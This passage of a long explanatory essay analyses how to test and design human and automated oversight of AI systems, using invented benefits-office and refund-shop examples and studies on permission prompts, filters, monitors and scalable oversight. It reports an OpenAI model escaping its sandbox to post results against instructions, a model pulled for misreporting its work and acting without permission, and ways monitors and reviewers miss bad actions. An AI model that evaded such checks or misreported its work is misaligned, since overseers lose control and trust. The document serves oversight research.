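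The seeds must resemble the errors the system really makes. If every seed contains a glaring contradiction on page one, the hit rate will be high, but the office won't learn whether officials would notice the payslip on page 31. Officials may also learn to recognise seeds by some trivial feature, such as a missing reference number. Seeds from appeals are also biased, because they include only errors that a claimant noticed and contested. Some harms can't be seen in a single file. To test whether the analyst would notice that the system wrongly refuses one group more often than another, the office would have to alter a copy of the monthly totals.

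Deciding how often to seed errors is harder. The EDPS notes that vigilance tends to decline when errors are rare. An official who expects more errors will probably check more carefully and object more readily, so a test with many seeded errors changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

| Invented figures: seeds per official per day | Share of the refusals she sees that are wrong | Days to reach 93 seeds, one official | Days to reach 93 seeds, team of eight | Extra review time for each official |
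|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 93 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 14% | 31 | 4 | 36 minutes |
| 10 | 29% | 10 | 2 | 2 hours |

With no seeds, 5% of the refusals she sees are wrong. At ten seeds a day the share is 29%, so her hit rate in that fortnight is weak evidence of her hit rate in an ordinary fortnight. She would also learn that 87% of the errors she meets are fake, and might take the real ones less seriously. With one seed a day, conditions stay close to normal, but the office needs more than four months to assess her.

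The best solution is probably to plant errors indefinitely, at a low rate and at irregular times. The slightly higher share of errors then becomes part of an official's ordinary work, so her hit rate in the test applies to the conditions in which she normally reviews claims. The office could also combine each official's results over several months instead of judging her every week. It would have to schedule a little more staff time, because one planted error a day for each of eight officials takes 96 minutes in total.

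A variation on this test can measure automation bias, which the AI Act treats only as a state of mind. The EDPS suggests an overseer could sometimes record her own decision before seeing the system's. The office could show officials the system's verdict on half of the seeded cases and hide it on the other half. It could also mix in some claims the system would pay, so that officials can't guess the hidden verdicts. If officials caught 80% of the errors without the verdict and 60% with it (invented figures), seeing the verdict would have lowered their detection rate by 20 percentage points.

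Seeding works less well for the refund shop, where serious faults are rare and each drill takes up the supervisor's whole shift. If the shop ran one unannounced drill a week, it would need almost two years to complete 93 drills. After a few drills, the shop can measure how quickly she responds, but it can't estimate with much confidence how often she would miss a fault.

### What experiments on overseers have found

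Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from existing experiments that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of this but adds that researchers still dispute the evidence. In some experiments people over-rely on algorithms, while in others they show "algorithm aversion", preferring a human forecast even after seeing the algorithm do better. In the benefits office, over-reliance would appear as a low hit rate and aversion as a high false-alarm rate. Laux concludes that nobody can currently say how reliable overseers are in general, and that people have to test them on the particular system.

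*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader result from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled over a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and rose in tasks that involved creating something. It also fell where the AI was better than the people, and rose where the AI wasn't.

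This fits the benefits office's figures, in which officials who catch most of the wrong refusals still add more mistakes than they remove. The office may still have reason to keep these officials, because overall performance gives a wrong payment the same weight as a wrong refusal. The studies are a few years old, and systems have improved a great deal since then. If the pattern still holds, stronger systems make it harder for an overseer to improve the results, though they also leave fewer errors to catch.

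The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Laux inferred from research on forecasting that experts might be less easily misled than untrained overseers. The mammogram result suggests that expertise protects less than an office might hope, at least in radiology.

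Explanations don't reliably help either. In another experiment, 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients and chose antidepressants, in some cases with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. They chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. Yet a 2023 study that the EDPS also cites found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and a good answer earns a reward. Sterz and colleagues found similarly inconsistent results for training and for showing confidence scores, although they also cite cases in which operators caught automated errors. So the benefits office can't assume that showing the system's reason on the screen makes its officials better reviewers, and has to compare their hit rates with and without it.

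The largest recent experiment concerned unfair recommendations. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. According to the EDPS, some of them received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests.

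That second finding affects how to design a test, because the record is the same whether an official missed an unfair recommendation or noticed it and let it pass. More training might help only in the first case. After each seeded error, the office could ask the official in confidence how suspicious she had been. If she often suspected the refusals she approved, the problem lies in how the office treats people who object.

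Gaube and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rieger and colleagues as evidence that overseers can fail to detect or correct inaccurate outputs, and that oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own. A test that counted only how many errors overseers caught would miss any errors or biases that oversight introduced.

### False assurance and the overseer who takes the blame

Green concludes from his survey that if people can't oversee algorithms effectively, requiring them to do so gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a human will check it, without anyone having to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use. Wilson and colleagues quote Green as saying that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

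People seem to find a human presence reassuring. Laux cites an experiment in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they learned that a human was in the loop. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks readers to choose between two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatments, one fully automatically and the other with doctors reviewing the plans. Most people would probably prefer the second hospital, but they can't tell from the description whether its doctors ever catch a bad plan.

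Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company mentions a human in the loop to make its system look as good as possible, without explaining what the human does or what difference she makes. The law can encourage this. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave developers a reason to claim that one did. The problem extends beyond Europe. In May 2026, Spatola observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers were making human review their default safeguard for AI in government.

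The objection also concerns the overseer herself. The researcher Madeleine Elish compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. The EDPS notes that investigators also criticised Uber's design for doing too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

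Two public-sector cases resemble the benefits office more closely. In both, an outsider could truthfully have said that a human was checking the decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

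The objection is strong against oversight that nobody has tested. It doesn't prove that overseers are useless, since officials with a hit rate of 0.60 save 7.2 people a day from a wrong refusal. But the objection still partly holds when test results are good, because a competent overseer can make a poor system tolerable enough to keep. Raising the officials' hit rate from 0.60 to 0.80 would cut the wrong refusals that go out from 4.8 a day to 2.4. Halving the system's errors would have the same effect without requiring officials to read faster. An office that measures only its officials might never consider improving the system.

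A test also gives the official some protection from blame. With a hit rate of 0.60, the team approves about 1,200 wrong refusals in a year of 250 working days, or 150 for each official. If the office has measured that rate and accepted it, it can't reasonably treat each wrong refusal she approves as her personal failure. Without the measurement, every wrong refusal that comes to light looks like carelessness by the official who signed it.

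### Designing oversight for fallible people

Laux proposes assuming that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and designing institutions that can cope. Democracies do this by holding regular elections and dividing power among several bodies. He derives six principles for overseeing AI, written mainly with public bodies in mind while the AI Act was still a draft.

The first is justification. Following a proposal by Green, a public body would write a report that explains why it needs the system and gives evidence that the proposed oversight works. If no evidence exists, the body would run experiments to produce it. Laux saw the value of such tests but thought that reading a duty to run them into the draft Act would go too far.

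Under the principle of periodical mandates, auditors would rotate so they don't go easy on a client to win the next contract. Limited competence means no oversight body should be able to expand its powers unchecked. Justiciability lets people challenge decisions through appeals and courts, and might make overseers liable for negligence. Liability needs care, since it could easily turn officials into the crumple zone that Elish describes.

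The principle of collective decisions is the easiest to check with numbers. Laux argues that a group of two is almost always too small to improve on its members' judgement, and that the AI Act's rule of two people for remote biometric identification would need a third person if it aimed to do so. Suppose that several officials review each refusal separately and that their mistakes are independent.

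| Invented figures: rule for overturning a refusal | Wrong refusals caught, of 12 | Correct refusals overturned, of 228 | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 7.2 | 22.8 | 48 |
| Two review, and either can overturn | 10.1 | 43.3 | 96 |
| Two review, and both must agree | 4.3 | 2.3 | 96 |
| Three review, and the majority decides | 7.8 | 6.4 | 144 |

Using two reviewers mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other, though their combined d′ rises from 1.53 to between 1.8 and 2. With three, the office catches slightly more wrong refusals and overturns far fewer correct ones, so Laux is broadly right. This takes 144 hours of review a day. The real gain would also be smaller, because officials who took the same course and use the same screen tend to miss the same errors. The EDPS adds that the second person can review a case after the first or at the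 same time. If she sees her colleague's decision before making her own, she may defer to it.

Laux doesn't claim that any of this guarantees safety. He is more confident that his principles will improve incentives than that they will improve competence, and he admits that rotation could make auditors less skilled. The EDPS raises the more serious doubt that adding people from the same organisation may not help if the organisation's norms are biased, as the Joint Research Centre's findings suggest they can be.

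The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed or overoptimistic. An office could turn many of them into tests.

| Assumption on the EDPS's list | How the benefits office could test it |
|---|---|
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Submit test claims with contradictory income records and count how many it refers to an official |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Compare hit rates with the system's verdict shown and hidden |
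| Overseers have the authority to decide | Ask officials in confidence about seeded errors they suspected but approved |
| People and machines work better together | Compare the harm from all mistakes with and without the officials |
| Explanations improve oversight | Compare hit rates with and without the system's stated reason |
| Overseers are able to do the task | Compare hit rates in the first and last hours of a shift |

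Much of the EDPS's advice concerns working conditions. It asks organisations to give overseers stable contracts, fair wages, healthy hours and enough time, and to make sure that nobody fears the consequences of overriding the system. It cites social media content moderation as an example to avoid. Technology companies often outsource this work to firms whose staff have seconds to judge violent or abusive material, often without mental health support. In the benefits office, working conditions would directly affect the test results, because a tired official has a lower d′ and one who fears her manager has a higher threshold. When an overseer misses something, the EDPS wants the organisation to examine how its procedures and alerts let that happen before asking why she didn't stop it.

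Laux's last principle, transparency, is the most direct reply to the charge of humanwashing. He wants public bodies in particular to publish the results of tests on their overseers, and he wants technical standards to require this. The benefits office could then tell claimants that a human approves every refusal, that its officials catch about six in ten of the system's wrong refusals, and that about one in 44 of the refusals they approve is still wrong. A claimant with that last figure in her letter could better judge whether to appeal.

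## Overseeing more than people can check

Planted errors can test how well an official judges the cases she reviews, but not what happens to cases she never sees. As AI systems do more work, people lose the ability to check it for three reasons. The system may act too fast for anyone to react, act too often for anyone to review everything, or produce work that an overseer could study for a week and still not know whether it is right.

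An organisation should find out which of these problems it faces before it spends money on a remedy. Hiring helps with volume, because twice as many reviewers can read twice as many cases. But ten supervisors take as long to react to a runaway payment as one, which is why the refund shop needed an automatic cap. Hiring more supervisors also doesn't help if the refund agent writes a long computer program and none of them can read code.

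### Five thousand actions a day

To issue a refund, the shop's agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks whether the goods came back, and pays. With four actions for each of 1,200 refunds, plus 200 extra emails, the agent takes 5,000 actions a day (all the shop's figures are still invented). If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check one action, checking them all would take seven people nearly six hours each. That might be as much work as issuing the refunds by hand.

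Suppose the supervisor has 75 minutes a day to review actions, enough for 150 of the 5,000, or 3%. If 50 of the 5,000 are bad, a random sample of 150 will contain 1.5 of them on average. With a hit rate of 0.60, she catches an average of 0.9 a day, or 1.8% of the bad actions. This gives almost no protection, but it is useful for measuring the agent's error rate. Over 20 working days, she would find about 18 bad actions. If the error rate doubled, she would find about 36, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce.

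An automatic filter can choose a better 150 actions to check. Suppose it flags 3% of the actions, including 40 of the 50 bad ones (80%). The supervisor then catches 24 of the 50 (48%) in the same 75 minutes.

The 48% is 0.80 times 0.60, which assumes that the bad actions the filter misses are unrelated to the ones she misses. If the filter mostly finds bad actions that she tends to miss, the result could be as low as 40%. If it mostly finds the ones she would recognise, the result could be as high as 60%. But then the bad actions that get past the filter would be ones she couldn't recognise either, and the same kinds would get through every day, however many reviewers the shop hired.

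The shop can't learn about these misses from the flagged actions. Only about one in 485 unflagged actions is bad, so if the supervisor read 30 a day, she would recognise a bad one roughly every 27 working days. Seeding errors is faster because the shop can feed known bad actions to the filter, count how many it flags, and then check whether she catches the rest.

Asking the filter to flag more may not help, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automatic guards for a programming agent. One asks a person to approve five actions. The other asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth routine request she is likely to click "approve" on a malicious one. The second guard involves more human oversight and is less safe. The shop might find something similar:

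| Invented figures: share of actions flagged | Bad actions flagged, of 50 | Supervisor's hit rate | Bad actions caught | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 0.65 | 16 | 25 min |
| 3% | 40 | 0.60 | 24 | 1 h 15 min |
| 10% | 45 | 0.45 | 20 | 4 h 10 min |

The filter sends her five more bad actions at 10% than at 3%, but she catches four fewer. Dividing the work among several reviewers would keep each of them fresher but cost more. The best setting depends on how quickly hit rates actually fall as workload grows, which the shop would have to measure.

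### What people do when software keeps asking

Many agents ask the user for permission before each action that might be risky. Most of the published figures on these requests come from programming, especially from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Users accept 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

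As with the VioGén recommendations, a high approval rate may be appropriate, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they approve.

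For an experiment in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

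Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the filter the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the filter. This comparison is weaker still, because an AI model graded the harm and users presumably chose their own mode.

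Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because these are reports of failures, they can't show how often review succeeds, but they suggest two fixes. Sending fewer requests would help users who have stopped reading them, and showing what a command would do would help users who read requests but can't interpret them.

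The user is also a poor choice of overseer in some ways because, unlike the refund supervisor, she doesn't have oversight as her job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that she has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate.

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of how people use agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions they do so in more than 40%. Their interruptions also rise, from about 5% of the agent's steps to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The extra interruptions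 show that users are watching some of the time, but not whether they interrupt at the right moments. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people who watch and interrupt review the remaining requests less closely.

### An automatic reviewer

The filter in Claude Code replaces most of these requests. According to Anthropic, it allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without a check. It also allows edits inside the user's project, which she can inspect and undo later. It sends everything else to a second AI model, which compares the proposed action with the user's instructions and a list of forbidden kinds of action. This model doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

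The filter checks each action in up to two stages. A quick first check leans towards blocking and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check reconsiders only the flagged actions, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks a person.

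The second check also lets more harm through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first check missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true combined rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up her work has not necessarily agreed to an irreversible deletion.

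Other tests gave different miss rates. In the experiment with paid testers, the filter missed 11% of dangerous actions. It missed 12% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for safety, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Because the rate depends so much on which dangerous actions the testers choose, an organisation that wants to use such a filter needs to measure the rate on its own work.

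The experiment also gives some evidence that the testers and the filter shared blind spots. The filter missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic reports that the testers rejected only six of these, or about 5%. They rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the filter blocked, or about 15%. If this pattern is typical, asking a person to approve whatever the filter passes would add little protection.

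The shop must also decide whether its filter should block actions automatically or send them to the supervisor. The filter flags 150 actions a day, of which 40 are bad and 110 are fine. Automatic blocking would stop all of them, whereas the supervisor, with a false-alarm rate of 0.10, stops 24 bad actions and 11 good ones. Her review therefore lets through 16 bad actions and 99 good ones. Automatic blocking makes sense when the agent can simply try again after a wrongful block. Her review is more valuable when a block would leave a customer without money that the shop owes.

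Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people caught so little in the experiment. Those testers were answering a stream of routine requests, and the experiment doesn't measure how well someone would do when examining one important change.

### Limits set before the agent starts

A limit set in advance applies to every action without anyone having to read each one, so it helps with both speed and volume. Examples include the shop's spending cap, permissions that determine which tools and data an agent can use, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can work without reaching anything outside.

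*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests sorting actions by risk into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval, and those it may never take. The refund shop could allow all 3,600 daily look-ups and any refund below €100 that matches a returned parcel, and forbid payments to an account other than the one the customer used. If that leaves 100 refunds and the 200 emails for approval, checking them takes two and a half hours instead of nearly 42. The study also recommends checkpoints that let people undo unwanted effects, so that they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand.

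The shop's €100 limit on refunds is more reliable if the payment account rejects larger refunds than if the shop only instructs the agent not to make them. The account's limit holds even when the agent misreads its instructions or somebody tricks it. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise want providers to minimise the agent's access rights through controls outside the AI model. They also recommend starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The inventory is useful because the shop can't limit an action that nobody knows the agent can take.

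Limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access may stop working. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments for agents that run under its filter, because the filter may allow some risky actions.

Users also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A rule may also become unsuitable after somebody writes it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found this problem with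 permissions set in advance. For example, a shop that allows refunds below €100 before Christmas may regret it in January, when customers return a faulty batch of €90 toys and somebody starts claiming refunds for toys they never bought.

### Anticipatory oversight

In the paper that distinguished a driver's plan from her individual manoeuvres, Baum and colleagues also develop limits of this kind into a fuller account of oversight. They think the usual methods fail for agents. An overseer who approves every action loses the benefit of delegating, and one who studies the totals afterwards may be too late to prevent the harm. Most of the overseer's work should therefore come before the agent starts and after it finishes.

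This builds on a theory of supervisory control by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who gave the supervisor of an automated process five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. As the machine does more by itself, monitoring becomes harder and the other jobs matter more. Managers delegate to employees in much the same way, but employees pick up many of the organisation's values through training and conversation, and can explain how they understand a task. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, so its user has to write those values down.

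Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers her messages, arranges meetings and declines requests. Before the agent starts, she writes what they call a normative agenda. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when the agent must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

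The inspection matters because she can't think of everything in advance. Suppose the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Until she sees the pattern, she doesn't realise that she never told the agent how much she values supervising students. The refund shop's owner might likewise find that her agent is strict with customers who write poorly, which she never intended.

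Three technical conditions have to hold for this to work. The agenda has to preserve reasons and exceptions, not just give the agent a flat list of rules. The overseer has to be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda and see patterns across many actions. Her revisions also have to reach the agent reliably and soon. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should put off using a system in high-risk settings if it can't meet these conditions. They think published failures of agents suggest that current systems don't meet the conditions.

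They also answer several objections. The most obvious is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, in which the paperwork looks impressive but changes nothing. They reply that their conditions make the illusion easier to identify but don't rule it out. The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the inspection. To test this, an auditor could change one item in the agenda of a test copy and check whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

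Another objection concerns moral luck. An overseer may look careful or careless depending on whether her agenda happened to cover the cases that arose. Baum and colleagues reply by separating the duty to explain a harm from blame for it. She always owes an explanation for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she made no mistake, but she deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This seems fair to her, but a customer who loses money will probably want more than an explanation, and Baum and colleagues leave the question of compensation to others.

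They concede that the method demands a lot of the overseer, who has to keep inspecting records and revising the agenda. At 5,000 actions a day, there are again too many records for her to inspect, so she still needs samples and filters. Their account also covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, not an organisation or several people who share the job. Both the benefits office and the shop would need it extended, because in each of them one person sets the rules and another watches the system.

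### Monitoring sequences of actions

The group leader's agent did nothing wrong in any single refusal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information somebody needs to judge it. Improving the approval request for each step can't solve this unless the request also shows what came before.

OpenAI met a more serious form of the problem in 2026 with a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when the company's staff began to use the model, it persisted where earlier models had given up, and sometimes acted outside the limits the staff had set. OpenAI's tests before release hadn't revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

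Many of OpenAI's controls had examined one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that reads the whole record of a session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

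To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gave no counts, and the model may not repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access. That is encouraging, but the period is short, and the company would partly depend on the same monitor to notice a problem.

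Monitoring sequences of actions returns some of the checking to the user. If an alert concerns a session of 2,000 actions, reading them all at 30 seconds each would take her almost 17 hours. She needs the monitor to show her the few actions that matter and explain how they fit together. But then she is judging the session from another AI system's selection, and if it leaves out the decisive step, she may well let the work continue. The monitor would also lose some of its evidence if models stopped writing their reasoning in a form that others can read.

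### When the overseer cannot judge the work

More time doesn't help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge the work. Suppose the refund agent writes a 3,000-line program to match parcels with orders. The supervisor can read every line and still not know whether the program works. The shop could hire a programmer, but AI systems may eventually produce work that no available expert can judge.

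Scalable oversight is an attempt to solve this by using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. In the shop, one system might claim that the program is sound, and the other that it counts a parcel twice if somebody scans it twice. The supervisor can't assess 3,000 lines of code, but she can test the second claim by scanning a parcel twice.

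Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. From the results, they gave each model separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The chance that the overseer wins is

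P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O) ÷ 400))

where S is the rating of the system under oversight and O is the overseer's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer who is 400 points behind in the game wins about 9% of the time.

A model's skill in one game may differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises with general ability, and levels off once further ability brings no benefit. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

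| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | A limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% | The study used only one size of group |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% | Real attacks can be more complex and span many files |
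| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Describing an escape is easier than carrying one out |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate has the highest rate partly because more capable models made better judges but not more successful debaters, perhaps because each debater faces an equally capable opponent. In the code game, the attacker gained more from general ability than the overseer did. Stronger models more often wrote a harmful function that worked, though they weren't better at hiding it.

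Even the result for debate is modest, because a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right about half the time. The judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show how well a person would do with the same help. The study also used models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have long overtaken, so the balance between attackers and overseers may have shifted since.

These percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. In one example from Engels and colleagues, the overseen system is 500 points ahead in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. Their formula gives a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three.

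They compare this with other dangerous technologies, for which regulators set numerical limits. The United States requires the expected rate of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 per year. None of the four games comes close to that reliability. For now, an organisation that can't judge an agent's work would be unwise to rely on another AI system's verdict alone, but it can restrict what the work can affect. The shop, for instance, could run the new program beside its old procedure for a month and have people investigate every parcel for which the two give different results.

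### Supervising only the filter

Suppose the shop lets its filter block bad actions automatically, and the supervisor no longer reads the agent's actions before they take effect. Instead, she sets the filter's threshold, plants errors to test it, looks at the weekly totals, and can switch off both the filter and the agent. Whether she still oversees the agent is debatable.

There is a good case that she does. Her new job resembles what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which they define as allowing for technical support. If she improves the filter to stop 45 of the 50 bad actions instead of 40, she prevents five more a day without reading any of them. Requiring her to read everything would produce a record of 5,000 approvals but probably much less protection.

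One objection to supervising only totals is that when the filter misses a bad action against an individual customer, nobody is in a position to stop it, and the supervisor may never hear of it. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should be able to disregard or override an output "in any particular situation", but a supervisor who sees only totals doesn't know when such a situation has arisen. The filter and the agent may also rely on similar models and fail on the same cases, while the filter's statistics look normal.

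Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't define an agent. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their autonomous use of tools. Nannini and colleagues expect any standard that puts Article 14 into practice to address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself.

The first answer is more convincing for the refund shop, provided that the supervisor also gets evidence about the agent that doesn't pass through the filter. She could use customers' complaints, the warehouse's parcel count and a small random sample of actions that the filter allowed. She also needs the authority to stop the agent when that evidence looks bad, even if the filter's own figures are good. This arrangement suits the benefits office less well, because somebody could lose her home over a single wrong refusal that the filter misses,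 even if the weekly totals are good. An official there should still decide each refusal, and a filter could help her choose which ones to read most carefully.

The shop can test whether its supervisor oversees more than the filter. In a full simulation of the refund process, including simulated complaints and parcel counts, a tester would make the filter allow everything while still reporting normal figures, then time how long the supervisor took to notice that bad refunds were going out. If she never noticed, she was supervising only the filter's reports, and nobody was overseeing the agent.

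## Keeping the controls valid as the system changes

A test result describes the system, the work and the people at the time of the test, and all three can change while the control stays the same. For example, a refund supervisor who notices a disabled filter within minutes this spring may miss it next spring. By then, the shop may have installed a newer agent and added another way to pay customers, and she will have sat through hundreds of quiet shifts.

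### Changes that undo a test

At least five kinds of change can invalidate a tested control. The examples and figures for the benefits office and the shop are still invented.

| Change | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | An update fixes most misread payslips but still misapplies a benefit rule | The officials' measured hit rate, which came from a different mix of errors |
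| New tools or permissions | The refund agent can now issue gift cards | The €2,000 cap, which limits only payments from the shop's bank account |
| New use | The fraud team starts using the system's scores to choose whom to investigate | The official's review, because she never sees the fraud team's choices |
| Drift in the data | More claimants have irregular earnings from several employers | Error rates and alert thresholds that the office calculated from last year's claims |
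| Overseers who grow used to the system | After months of mostly sound refusals, an official opens fewer documents | Hit rates and reaction times from her first weeks |

A new version of the system can lower the officials' hit rate even when it is an improvement. Suppose six of the 12 wrong refusals a day come from misread payslips, of which officials catch 80%, and six from misapplied rules, of which they catch 40%. Their overall hit rate is 0.60. An update then removes five of the six payslip errors. The officials now catch an average of 3.2 of the remaining seven, a hit rate of 0.46, although they review as well as before. Claimants are better off, since 3.8 wrong refusals go out each day instead of 4.8. But the office can no longer tell claimants that its officials catch six in ten, and a manager who looked only at the hit rate might order retraining that the officials don't need.

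A new version can also defeat a control that held only because earlier versions gave up. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026, for example, was told to post its results on a programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then uploaded the results. Earlier models had been less persistent and had dropped that part of the task. The sandbox had the same weakness all along, so its record with earlier models was poor evidence that it would contain this one.

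Newer versions can also behave worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. If the shop's supervisor relied on the agent's own account of its work, a model like this would weaken her control even if it issued refunds more accurately.

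### One check per task

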